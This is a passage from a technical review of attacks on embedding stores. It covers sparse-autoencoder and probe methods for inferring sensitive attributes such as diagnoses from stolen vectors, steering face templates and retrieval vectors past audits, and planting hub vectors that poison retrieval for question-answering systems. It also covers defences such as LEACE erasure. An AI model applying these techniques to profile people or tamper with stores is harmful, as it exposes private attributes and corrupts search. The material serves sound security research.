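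This result is more striking because the SAEs had the advantage of prior training on a large, general collection of activations, whereas the ordinary probes learned only from the labelled examples.

An SAE probe can fail on new data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it was inactive on the French phrase. A thief who chose features using English records and applied them to a multilingual store could have the same problem.

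SAEs had one notable success. Many labels are wrong in a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single SAE feature, chosen using the faulty labels, classified the mislabelled sentences correctly much more often than logistic regression did. One feature fits labelling mistakes less easily than a probe with thousands of weights. An attacker with systematically wrong labels might benefit in the same way, though SAEs gave no average advantage when the errors were random.

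All of these tests used activations from inside a language model rather than stored embeddings. The information inequality applies to both, but language models and embedding models are trained for different purposes, so an SAE could reduce the number of labels needed by a different amount on stored embeddings.

### Later comparisons

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite result. Classifiers using SAE features beat classifiers using a language model's internal vectors on safety-related tasks such as detecting toxic text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, traced part of the disagreement to the baseline, since Gallifant and colleagues compared their classifiers with probes that used only the last token.

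Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes with access to every token beat ordinary probes that saw only the last token on 19.6% of datasets. The figure dropped to 8.7% when they added an ordinary probe that learned which tokens to attend to. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that both methods should receive the same information, but caution that the baseline may not explain the whole difference between the two studies' results, since the studies also used different data and ways of choosing features. Someone who steals one vector per record has no tokens to choose among, so SAE probes would lose this advantage.

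SAEs might do worse than classifiers because language models may not represent traits as straight directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removed this possibility by testing both on artificial vectors of 768 numbers, built from 16,384 known directions with only a few dozen active at a time. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged vectors that have a trait with the share of vectors with the trait that get flagged, and equals 1 when both are perfect. Even though the data fitted the SAEs' assumptions exactly, the features of the best SAE averaged about 0.88, while logistic regression averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common traits.

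There is less evidence on real embeddings. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) examined SAEs trained on sentence embeddings, among other vectors, and checked whether their features matched known facts about each sentence, such as "actor" being its subject. Ordinary SAEs reconstructed the vectors well but matched these facts less closely than SAEs trained with labels. This comparison doesn't test whether either kind of SAE beats a probe. For face templates, Todorov and colleagues compared SCOUT with image-editing methods, but not with a probe.

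### Known and unknown attributes

Five researchers at Cornell and Berkeley accept most of the negative results but think the results cover only one kind of task. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish tasks in which the user names a concept from tasks in which the user wants to find out which concepts matter. The 113 tests are all of the first kind, as is a second evaluation they discuss, of 500 concepts, in which four simpler methods beat an SAE. They argue that SAEs are weaker for acting on known concepts, partly because the code loses information, but stronger for discovering unknown ones. By "unknown" they mean only that the user couldn't have named the concept beforehand, so it may be a familiar one.

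Their main evidence on embeddings is a method called HypotheSAEs, which the same five researchers described in Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. It takes a set of texts and an outcome, such as speeches in Congress and the speaker's party, and looks for traits of the texts that predict the outcome:

1. It trains an SAE on embeddings of the texts, made with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.
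2. It fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.
3. A language model reads texts on which the surviving features are active and describes what those texts have in common.

In the Congress data, the method found that speakers who criticised tax breaks for the wealthy were more likely to be Democrats, and those who discussed illegal immigration were more likely to be Republicans. Across speeches, news headlines and restaurant reviews, 45 of the 60 relationships it proposed were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. It cost about as much as a standard topic model, and was more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods that rely on language models throughout.

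Suppose someone has copied a store of embeddings of customer-support messages and wants to know which customers are pregnant. If the encoder is open or sold as a service, they can have a language model write or label a few hundred messages, then embed those messages and train a probe. They could also use the candidate matching described by Zhu and colleagues, which needs no labels. An SAE might save them the labelling, but such labels are cheap, and the tests on activations give little reason to expect a more accurate result. This conclusion could change, because Peng and colleagues note that SAEs have begun to do better on known concepts, especially when cost matters.

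Suppose the thief has no attribute in mind and wants to know what the store reveals. They can't train a probe without first choosing an attribute, but an SAE gives them a list of features to look through. They might notice a feature for messages about a bereavement or an unpaid debt and search for the people it flags. Once they know what to look for, they can train an ordinary probe on it, which will probably extract the attribute more accurately than the feature does.

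Someone who steals stored embeddings has alternatives to a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They can group similar vectors and match each group to public texts, reconstruct a sample of the messages and read them, or ask a language model for a thousand sensitive attributes, which would include health, religion and sexuality, and test each one. An SAE would help most with attributes specific to one collection, which a general list would leave out.

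Using an SAE may also make the search cheaper. Jiang and colleagues found that describing the differences between collections of text cost two to eight times as much with a language model alone as with SAE features, partly because the features can be reused for each new comparison. But both their method and HypotheSAEs need the original texts, and HypotheSAEs also needs a known outcome for each text. Both are good evidence that SAEs help people explore data they already hold. A thief exploring stolen vectors would first have to name the features using public texts, which may contain no clear examples of some features.

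### Features that change between training runs

The list an SAE produces depends partly on chance. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that separate training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries and codes. They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two SAEs with the same dictionary can rebuild the vectors equally well and still activate different features on the same vector. Their modified SAE is more stable, but the standard kind remains common.

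*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on activations from 5 million and 50 million tokens, feature by feature, with one trained on 500 million. By a strict standard, only 2% of the features matched at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Yet a single well-chosen feature identified known concepts about equally well at all three training sizes. Many different SAE dictionaries can apparently detect an attribute equally well.

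SAEs may give more consistent results on embeddings than on activations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of many sizes on vectors from two large text encoders, one of them Google's Gemini Embedding 2. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. When they trained SAEs on five different collections of text, any two shared between 26% and 59% of their features. An attacker could therefore train an SAE on embeddings of public text and expect some of its features to apply to stolen embeddings from the same encoder. These experiments used different matching standards, so the percentages don't show how much more stable embeddings are than activations.

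Instability across training runs is a greater problem for a defender than for an attacker. The attacker needs only one run that finds something useful, and can try several because training an SAE on face templates takes about 20 minutes. A hospital that trains one SAE and finds no feature for a diagnosis has learned very little, because another run might have found one and a probe might detect the diagnosis anyway.

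### Rare attributes

SAEs tend to learn common traits first. The reconstruction loss is an average over all the vectors, so a feature that is active on one vector in 10,000 can reduce it by at most one ten-thousandth of the reduction on that vector. Because the dictionary has limited room, training will usually fill it with more frequent features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove a version of this for vectors that are exact sums of a few underlying directions. Under their assumptions, an SAE with the right sparsity recovers the most prevalent directions, and a larger one also recovers rarer ones.

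An attacker who already suspects a rare diagnosis can collect examples of it and train a probe, however few people in the store have it. Someone who relies on an SAE to suggest attributes may never see the diagnosis. They could use a bigger dictionary or train on vectors that include more unusual cases, but choosing those vectors requires some idea of what to look for.

A feature can also miss people who have the attribute. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe absorption, in which a specialised feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a diabetes feature might be inactive on patients whose vectors activate a more specific feature for diabetic eye disease. An attacker who listed only the patients with an active diabetes feature would then leave out some of the clearest cases, so the feature's absence from a code is not good evidence that a person does not have diabetes.

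### Wrong names for features

A language model usually writes the descriptions of features, and these are sometimes wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Jiang and colleagues had a language model write new descriptions for 200 features before relying on them in one analysis.

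A wrong description does little harm to an attacker who has labels, because they can choose the Italian feature by its performance. An attacker who is browsing for ideas relies on the description, so they would either overlook the feature or conclude that many of the people in the embedding store were scientists.

Movva and colleagues derive a bound on the damage. Let S be the difference in how often an outcome occurs between texts with a trait and texts without it. Then

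S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

where δ is small when the description fits the feature closely. To calculate it, take the smaller of two rates: how often the described trait is present when the feature is active, and how often the feature is active when the trait is present. Subtract this from 1, then divide by the share of texts without the feature or the share without the trait, whichever is smaller.

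Suppose a feature separates an outcome by 0.4, and both the feature and the described trait occur in 2% of texts. If the two rates are both 0.9, δ is 0.1/0.98, or about 0.10, so the trait must separate the outcome by at least 0.30. If they are both 0.6, δ is about 0.41, which exceeds 0.4, so the bound doesn't guarantee any separation. An attacker needs the original texts, or public texts embedded with the same encoder, to measure these rates. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend treating each description as a hypothesis to test on new examples, including some chosen because they resemble the trait but don't have it.

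### Readable neurons and dimensions

SAEs became popular because individual neurons in language models seemed to respond to many unrelated things. Recent evidence suggests that single units are often easier to interpret than they seemed. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares an SAE with a dictionary made from a language model's own dimensions, which needs no training. In tests on topics, languages and professions, a probe that used one entry from this dictionary was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for one SAE feature. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which individual neurons separated facts about geography better than SAE features did.

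If the numbers in stored embeddings were as readable, an attacker could browse them without training an SAE. There is some reason to doubt it. A neuron has its own cutoff or curve that the network applies to it separately, which gives the network a reason to use individual neurons for particular things. The numbers in a finished embedding usually don't. If R is a rotation applied to every vector in a store, then

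cos(Ru, Rv) = cos(u, v)

so every search returns the same results, and the contrastive loss doesn't change either. A rotation would nevertheless scramble any meaning that the individual numbers had. The training objective therefore gives an encoder no reason to put sex or age in a particular position. The network could still do so as a side effect of how it computes the vector, as language models seem to do in some of their dimensions, and only tests on embeddings can show whether it does.

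Whether an embedding's individual dimensions are readable would make no difference to an attacker with a linear probe. Rotating the vectors and the probe's weights together changes neither the predictions nor the penalty that keeps the weights small. Readable dimensions would mainly help an attacker with no labels, who also benefits most from a sparse autoencoder.

### An experiment that would settle the question

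A decisive experiment would give two teams the same stolen vectors, access to the encoder, and public data, but give only one team a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Both could use the same amount of computing and of labelling by a language model. The team without an SAE must also be able to use the unlabelled vectors, for instance by clustering them. Otherwise, an advantage for the SAE might only show that unlabelled data helps.

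In the first half, the organisers would name the attributes and give both teams the same labelled examples, in sets of perhaps 0, 10, 30, 100 and 1,000. Each team would choose its method using only those examples and then rank everyone in the store. The organisers would compare the AUROCs among people with the same authorised label, so that neither team got credit for imputation. They could also compare how many labels each team needed to reach the same score. If the team with the SAE needed 30 and the other team needed 300, the SAE would have reduced the number of labels needed by nine-tenths.

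The test would need many attributes, both common and rare. In a store of 10,000 people, 200 of whom have an attribute, an AUROC near 0.8 is uncertain by about 0.04 either way. Comparing the teams on the same people makes the difference between them less uncertain, but the result for a single attribute could still be misleading. Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that the average benefit of sparse autoencoders would be close to zero, at least when the teams have some labels.

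In the second half, the organisers would not tell the teams which attributes to look for. They would hold records of, say, 50 attributes of the people in the store and give each team a fixed number of hours to report the attributes it could find in the vectors. A team would gain a point for each attribute it found and could detect in people it had not examined, and lose a point for each it reported wrongly. The team with the SAE would repeat the exercise with several training runs to show how much its success depended on luck. The results from HypotheSAEs suggest that this team would find more attributes, but every method in that paper had the original texts and a known outcome to explain. The team's advantage could be much smaller with only vectors to work from.

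## Changing an attribute inside a stored vector

An attacker who can write to a store can use an attribute's direction to change the attribute instead of reading it. They could make a face template resemble a bald person's, or make a document's vector look more relevant to a subject the document barely mentions. Interpretability researchers call this steering and mostly use it to test what a direction represents.

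### Adding a direction and rescaling

Steering a stored vector takes three steps. The attacker adds a multiple of a direction, rescales the result to length 1, and writes it back in place of the original:

x′ = (x + αd) / ‖x + αd‖

Here x is the stored vector, d is the direction (both of length 1), and α is the strength of the edit. If c is the cosine similarity between x and d, the edited vector's similarity to the original is

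cos(x′, x) = (1 + αc) / √(1 + 2αc + α²)

When the direction is at right angles to the vector, c is 0 and the formula simplifies to 1/√(1 + α²). Suppose the vector is (1, 0) and the direction is (0, 1). A strength of 0.4 gives (1, 0.4), which rescales to (0.93, 0.37). This turns the vector by 22° and leaves it with a similarity of 0.93 to the original. A strength of 1 gives (1, 1), which rescales to (0.71, 0.71). This turns the vector by 45°, halfway to the attribute's direction, and lowers the similarity to 0.71. Unrelated directions in a space of 512 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the simplified formula is usually a good approximation.

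O'Neill and colleagues note that raising a feature's strength in an SAE and decoding amounts to adding a multiple of the feature's direction. Adding that multiple to the original vector is better than storing the SAE's reconstruction, because the reconstruction is lossy. In SCOUT's case, storing the reconstruction would alter a template more than steering it at strength 0.4 does.

The formula works with any direction. An attacker with labels could use the weights of a linear probe, or the average vector of people with the attribute minus the average vector of people without it. An SAE can supply a direction without labels, and that direction might change the rest of the vector less.

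### Editing face templates

Todorov and colleagues edited templates using the features SCOUT found. To measure each edit, they decoded the template into a picture of a face before and after it, then used CLIP to score how well each picture fitted the concept. The attribute gain is the score after the edit minus the score before it. The phrases they used for scoring were different from those they had used to find the feature.

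Editing 100 templates towards "bald" at strength 0.4 gave an average gain of 0.28 to 0.53, depending on the face encoder. Todorov and colleagues then compared SCOUT with two programs that edit a picture of the face and embed the result. The table gives the largest gain each method reached on celebrity photographs, followed by the edited template's cosine similarity to the original.

| Concept | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
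|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.49 | 0.88, 0.55 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.66 |
| Smiling | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.47 |
| East Asian | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.46 |

SCOUT's edits changed the templates much less for a similar gain, though its gain for "East Asian" was smaller. All three methods changed the template most for this concept, perhaps because ancestry affects much of what distinguishes one face from another.

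The gains in the table are close to the best cases. Todorov and colleagues extended each curve until fewer than 10% of the photograph-encoder combinations could reach the gain, and they averaged the similarity over only the combinations that did. A typical template probably shows a smaller gain, as the average gains at strength 0.4 suggest.

The measurement also depends on the decoder that generates the face and on CLIP, which scores it. Todorov and colleagues decoded edited templates from one encoder with two decoders, and the scores rose with both, though by different amounts. The effect is therefore unlikely to be specific to one decoder. But CLIP scored every picture, so a high gain for "East Asian" doesn't establish that the edit would change the prediction of a probe trained on people's recorded ethnicity.

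An edit can also change attributes that the attacker didn't choose. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that strengthening "bearded" or "glasses" in image embeddings pushed a gender classifier towards "male", while "blonde" pushed it towards "female". This happens whenever the edited direction isn't at right angles to the weights of the other attribute's classifier.

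### Why recognition survives the edit

Todorov and colleagues also tested whether edited templates still matched their owners. They took pairs of photographs of the same person and edited one template in each pair at strength 1, repeating the test for every direction in the SAE's dictionary. Before editing, the four encoders missed 0.20% to 0.33% of true matches. The largest increase in any encoder's miss rate from editing a single direction was 0.50 percentage points, from 0.23% to 0.73%.

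This may seem surprising, since an edit of that strength reduces the template's similarity to the original to about 0.71. But a recognition system only checks whether two templates are similar enough. If a new photograph's template has similarity s to the stored template and is at right angles to the edited direction, its similarity after the edit is

cos(x′, y) = s / √(1 + α²)

Suppose two photographs of someone have a similarity of 0.6 and the system accepts anything above 0.2. An edit at strength 1 reduces the similarity to 0.42, so the system still recognises the person.

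Todorov and colleagues set a lenient threshold, at which 1% of pairs of different people would match. A border gate would accept far fewer strangers, so it would require a higher similarity. With a threshold of 0.45, it would reject the person in this example after the edit. The test also compared pairs of photographs, so it doesn't show how well the system would find an edited template among millions, where that template must score higher than everyone else's.

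At a lenient threshold, an edit could go unnoticed because the person can still use the system and has no reason to complain. The database is also unlikely to detect the edit. Wanger (2026), in *VectorSmuggle*, surveyed the documentation of seven widely used vector stores and search libraries, including Pinecone, Qdrant and Milvus, and found none with a built-in check on the contents of vectors. The survey did not cover checks that operators may have added themselves.

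Changing "bald" in a template does little harm if the system uses the template only to recognise people. It would matter if another program read attributes from the same store, for example to estimate customers' ages or search for people who fit a description. That program could get the wrong answer while recognition still worked. Todorov and colleagues didn't test this. They present template editing as a way to study encoders and generate varied data.

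### Steering a search query

A user can steer a query without write access to the store. They edit the vector of their own query and search with it, which changes only their own results. The service must accept vectors as queries, and many accept only text.

O'Neill and colleagues tried this on 50 questions about astronomy and 50 about machine learning. They switched off one feature in each query and strengthened an unrelated one, then showed a language model the top ten papers before and after. The model had to pick the changed features from five options. At the same similarity to the original query (0.75), it was about 20% more accurate than when another language model had rewritten the query in words, so steering gave finer control than rewording.

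The evidence in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (Shin and Kim, 2026) consists of individual examples. In one, the query was a sentence about updated safety guidelines for operators of heavy machinery. When Shin and Kim switched off a feature for industrial safety, the top result fell to ninth place and sentences about changes in regulations rose. They searched with a vector rebuilt from the remaining features. Since their SAE misses about 7% of the variation in the vectors, some of the reordering may come from the rebuilding.

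The effects can be modest. In *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024) ran a search about the main purpose of a university education. Strengthening a feature for employment raised the number of results about jobs from two to three out of five, and strengthening one for learning raised the number about personal development from three to five. Strengthening features too much made searches less accurate.

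### Editing stored documents and profiles

Editing a stored record affects everyone who searches the store. Kang and colleagues also edited document vectors. For each query, they found the most active feature and strengthened it in the vectors of the relevant documents. They measured the results with mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the first relevant document. The score rose from 0.36 without edits to 1.0 with the strongest edits, meaning a relevant document came first for every query.

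Kang and colleagues' result shows that someone with write access could push a chosen document to the top for a known query. Such an attacker wouldn't need a feature, however, because they could replace the document's vector with the query's own, which has a similarity of 1 to the query. The result isn't a method for better search, because Kang and colleagues chose the documents knowing the right answers.

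The attacker may have to keep the edit small in case an auditor recomputes the vector from the text. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, calculated how much a small edit can do. Suppose that, measured as angles, the right passage lies 40° from a query and the closest wrong passage lies 45° away. An attacker who turns the wrong passage's vector more than 5° towards the query puts it first. In general, the attack works when

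θ(wrong) − θ(right) < arccos τ

where τ is the lowest cosine similarity to the recomputed vector that the auditor accepts. The table gives the share of questions about Wikipedia passages for which an attacker could do this by editing one vector, among those where the right passage originally came first. In the columns marked "related questions", the attacker knows other questions about the same passage but not the user's wording.

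| Lowest cosine accepted | Largest turn | BGE-M3, exact question | BGE-M3, related questions | MiniLM, exact question | MiniLM, related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 24.6% | 4.5% | 16.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 74.9% | 21.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 99.6% | 62.2% | 91.9% | 30.8% |

A face template rotated by 45° can usually still pass a lenient recognition test, but rotating a rival passage's embedding by 5° to 7° is enough to push a typical passage out of first place in a search. Search is more sensitive because it ranks close competitors, while recognition only requires enough similarity to the right person.

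These edits need an encoder and some likely questions, but no interpretability tool. A feature might help someone promote a document across a whole theme rather than for particular questions. They could also turn the vector towards the average of many questions on that theme, as the attacker with related questions does. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches.

In recommendation systems, a person's stored profile acts as the query, so editing it changes what the system recommends to them. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) steered the profiles of 1,000 randomly chosen users of a film recommender. Strengthening a feature for the director David Lynch moved the profiles towards *Blue Velvet* and *Mulholland Drive* and, to a lesser extent, *Eraserhead*. The experiment tested a way to let people adjust their own recommendations, but someone with write access to the profiles could make the same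 change without asking them.

### Planting vectors that attract many queries

An attacker who wants to disrupt a whole store can do more damage by adding new vectors than by steering existing ones. Li and colleagues, whose attack plants vectors near the centres of clusters, explain why those positions attract so many searches. Suppose that the vectors in a cluster are independent draws from one distribution with total variance m, and that c is now the centre of the cluster. On average,

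‖x − y‖² = 2m and ‖x − c‖² ≈ m

for two vectors x and y. The centre is therefore closer to a typical vector than another typical vector is, by a factor of about √2. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, these distances vary little, so the centre often beats every real vector in the cluster. The effect disappeared in simulations with only ten dimensions.

The planted vectors made up as much as about 80% of the top-ten results, but only about 30% with some other documents and encoders. The attack also lowered the score of a system that answers questions using the retrieved documents, from 51.8 to 37.0 on one set of questions and from 23.2 to 7.5 on another. But it enlarged the database by 1%, and an operator might notice 10,000 additions to a database of a million vectors.

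A single vector can also be the top result for many searches. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), one planted item ranked first for 21,136 queries on a collection of captioned photographs, while the most popular genuine item ranked first for 102. The gap was much smaller in other cases, and in the most resistant one the planted item ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the most popular genuine item.

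An attacker can carry out either attack without knowing what a direction means. Li and colleagues' attack needs only standard clustering software and some vectors from the same encoder. Interpretability gives an attacker more selective control, such as changing one attribute of one person, but adds little if the goal is to make bad results appear everywhere.

Unusual popularity also makes planted vectors easier to find. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) reports finding 90% of them by flagging the most suspicious 0.2% of records. Li and colleagues tried removing vectors that came up too often in searches based on the store's own contents. On one collection, this reduced the planted vectors' share of top-ten results from 77% to 7% when the attacker had used the stored vectors to find the centres. When the attacker had used public queries instead, the share fell only from 93% to 92%.

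These methods would probably miss a steered face template because it doesn't attract an unusual number of searches. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) proposes checking vectors as they enter the store and assumes the attacker cannot alter those already there.

### Whether steering helps extraction

Steering a stolen vector, like computing its sparse code, adds no information about the vector's owner, so it cannot reveal more about them. If the attacker steers a face template towards "bald" and decodes it, the picture will probably show a bald head whether or not the person has hair.

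Steering a query might help someone who can search a store but not download its vectors. As the strength of the edit grows, the original query matters less and x′ approaches the direction d itself. The search then ranks each stored vector v by

cos(v, d) = v · d

which is the same order that a linear probe with weights d would produce. The attacker could simply submit d as the query and receive the records that score highest for the attribute. They would see only as many as the service returns, and those would include false positives. The weights of an ordinary probe would serve as well as an SAE feature. None of these studies tested this attack, but the formula applies to any store that ranks by cosine similarity and accepts vectors as queries.

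Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026) found in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* that steering a language model's internal activations can make it reveal more of the personal data it memorised in training. A stored embedding, by contrast, doesn't generate text.

### Detecting edits and known cases

An auditor who still has the source text or photograph can recompute its vector and compare it with the stored one. If the store keeps full-precision vectors, an edit that leaves a similarity of 0.91, or an angle of 24°, would stand out. However, many stores compress vectors, so even unedited vectors differ from the recomputed ones. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found maximum differences of 23° to 40° with product quantisation, a common compression method. An audit that allows for such differences would also accept the 24° edit, provided no other error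 added to it.

They tested the weakness on a compressed store of 57,638 documents, altering one document's vector for each of 60 queries. All 60 altered vectors passed the audit, and 25% of them put the attacker's document first. They propose recomputing the compressed code from the text, requiring it to match the stored code apart from rounding differences, and then storing the recomputed version. An organisation that has deleted the original photographs, perhaps to protect people's privacy, can't do this.

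Without the originals, an operator can look for vectors that seem statistically unusual. Wanger tested this on attackers who hide data in embeddings. Detectors identified the altered vectors perfectly (an AUROC of 1.0) when the attacker had added the same offset to all of them, but did no better than chance on small rotations. Steering many templates in one direction resembles adding a shared offset, so it might leave a detectable trace. But the offset in this test was large enough to reduce the average similarity to 0.53, and a gentle edit to one person's template would be much harder to detect.

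Wanger proposes signing each vector cryptographically when the encoder produces it, so that any later change invalidates the signature. Someone who controls the signing key, or alters the vector before it is signed, can still get a false vector accepted.

All the steering results above come from laboratory experiments, and there appear to be no reports of an attack that changed an attribute inside a stored vector on a live system. The OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024), an entry in its record of AI incidents, describes hundreds of unsecured language-model servers and vector databases that exposed emails, financial records and passwords for software services, but it doesn't describe altered vectors. Cisco's post *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised* lists several attacks as real-world incidents, but these involved planted documents or demonstrations by researchers.

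The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Wanger found no vector store with a built-in, tamper-evident record of changes to its vectors, so an operator might have no way to discover an edit later.

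## Removing an attribute before vectors are shared

Steering moves a vector along an attribute's direction. An organisation can also use that kind of direction to remove the attribute from embeddings before storing or sharing them, in the hope that a probe trained on the edited vectors will fail to predict it. This method, called concept erasure, edits finished vectors, so it doesn't require retraining the encoder, but it does require examples labelled with the attribute.

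### Subtracting the difference between two averages

The simplest eraser averages the vectors of people with the attribute, and separately those of people without it. Let d be the first average minus the second, and μ the average of all the vectors. The eraser removes the part of each vector that lies along d:

x′ = x − [ d · (x − μ) / (d · d) ] d

Suppose two groups of equal size have the average vectors (4, 1) and (2, 1). The difference between the averages, d, is (2, 0), and the overall average, μ, is (3, 1). The eraser changes the first number in every vector to 3, so both groups now average (3, 1).

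Giving the groups equal average vectors is enough to defeat a linear probe. The probe's average score for a group is its score for the group's average vector, so no choice of weights can then give the groups different average scores. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, also proved the converse, that if no linear probe can do better than giving everyone the same answer, the group averages must be equal.

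### The smallest edit that equalises the averages

Many edits make the averages equal, and some damage the vectors more than others. Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared change. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), has the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The matrix W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part associated with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no attribute this simplifies to

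r(x) = x − [ w · (x − μ) / (w · d) ] d, with w = Σ⁻¹d

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the vectors vary together. LEACE moves each vector along d, as the simple eraser does, but uses a different set of weights, w, to decide how far.

For example, suppose each vector has two numbers with averages of 0, variances of 2 and 1, and a covariance of 1. The groups' averages differ by 1, in the first number only. The simple eraser sets the first number to 0. LEACE, with w = (1, −1), sets the first number equal to the second, so (3, 2) becomes (2, 2) instead of (0, 2). Both methods make the groups' averages equal, but LEACE keeps the part of the first number that can be predicted from the second, and its average squared change is half as large.

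LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier has a lower loss than a constant guess on the data used to fit LEACE. This applies to the losses that classifiers usually minimise, such as logistic loss, but not to every measure of success, such as how often a classifier ranks one group above another. For example, the scores {−2, 1, 1} and {0, 0, 0} both average 0, but a score from the first group is higher than one from the second in two-thirds of pairs. On new records the guarantee holds only approximately, because LEACE estimates the averages it uses from a sample.

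### Attributes that survive erasure

Equal averages don't stop a nonlinear classifier from telling two groups apart. Suppose one group has the values −3 and 3 and the other has −1 and 1. Both average 0, and ranking people by their values predicts their group no better than guessing. But the absolute values are 3 in the first group and 1 in the second, so a cutoff of 2 separates them. A neural network can compute an absolute value with two hidden units.

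Real embeddings have the same weakness. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to face templates, then tried to predict sex from the results. A linear classifier's balanced accuracy fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, slightly below chance. A neural network's balanced accuracy was 95.8% before erasure and 96.0% after.

Sharma found the same with age in retinal photographs. After LEACE, linear probes could no longer predict whether patients were 60 or older, but a network with one hidden layer still had an AUROC of 0.721 on vectors from the RETFound encoder, compared with 0.722 before erasure. But on a much smaller collection of 420 eyes, erasure reduced the network's AUROC from 0.896 to 0.774.

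If an organisation checks the erasure by running a linear probe on the same data used to fit the eraser, the probe's AUROC will be exactly 0.5, whatever else the vectors reveal.

### Why hiding an attribute overall exposes it within a diagnosis

Shared embeddings usually have an authorised use, and a second problem arises when the attribute to be erased is related to that use. He et al. study this with the hospital X-rays described earlier, where pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) is the authorised diagnosis and the presence of a chest tube should stay private.

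Suppose again that 70% of patients with tubes and 20% of patients without them have pneumothorax. A linear score for the disease might average 1 among patients who have it and 0 among those who don't. If the score carries no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, these averages are the same with or without a tube. Patients with tubes then average 0.7 and patients without them average 0.2. LEACE makes every linear score average the same in the two groups, so it would have to change these averages.

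In general, the gap between the groups' averages is

gap = b (g₁ − g₀)

where b is the difference in disease rates from the ceiling formula, here 0.5, and g₁ and g₀ are the average scores of patients with and without the disease. The gap is zero only if b is zero or if g₁ equals g₀, and in the second case the score's average no longer distinguishes the sick from the healthy. He and colleagues conclude that when task and attribute are associated, no release that keeps a linear task signal can hide the attribute linearly both overall and within each task label.

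One way to close the gap is to lower the score of every patient with a tube by 0.5:

| Patient | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Tube, pneumothorax | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tube, no pneumothorax | 0 | −0.5 |
| No tube, pneumothorax | 1 | 1 |
| No tube, no pneumothorax | 0 | 0 |

Both groups now average 0.2. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with tubes score 0.5 lower, which is the conditional leakage the hospital wanted to prevent. The score is also less useful for identifying a collapsed lung, since a patient with a tube and a collapsed lung now scores only 0.5 higher than a patient with neither.

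A stronger eraser can't avoid the conflict. He et al. prove that if the vectors are completely independent of the tube but still carry information about the diagnosis, anyone who knows the diagnosis can learn something about the tube from them.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues therefore change what the eraser tries to equalise. Their version, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), compares patients with and without tubes separately within each diagnosis. This gives two differences, and the eraser removes both directions at once:

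r(x) = x − W⁺P_C W(x − μ)

where P_C picks out the two directions after rescaling. On the fitting data, no linear classifier can then beat a constant guess about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The difference that the diagnosis itself explains remains. To fit the eraser, the hospital must know both the diagnosis and the tube status of its patients, but it can then apply the same formula to every vector without knowing either.

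The researchers fitted the erasers on one group of patients, trained the attackers on a second, and tested on a third. The attackers knew the tube status of some patients in the release and trained on those patients' erased vectors. The table gives AUROCs for vectors from RAD-DINO, the radiology encoder.

| What the classifier predicts | Unaltered | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis (best attack) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
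| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis (logistic regression) | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, among all patients, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Pneumothorax (linear probe) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax (neural network) | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

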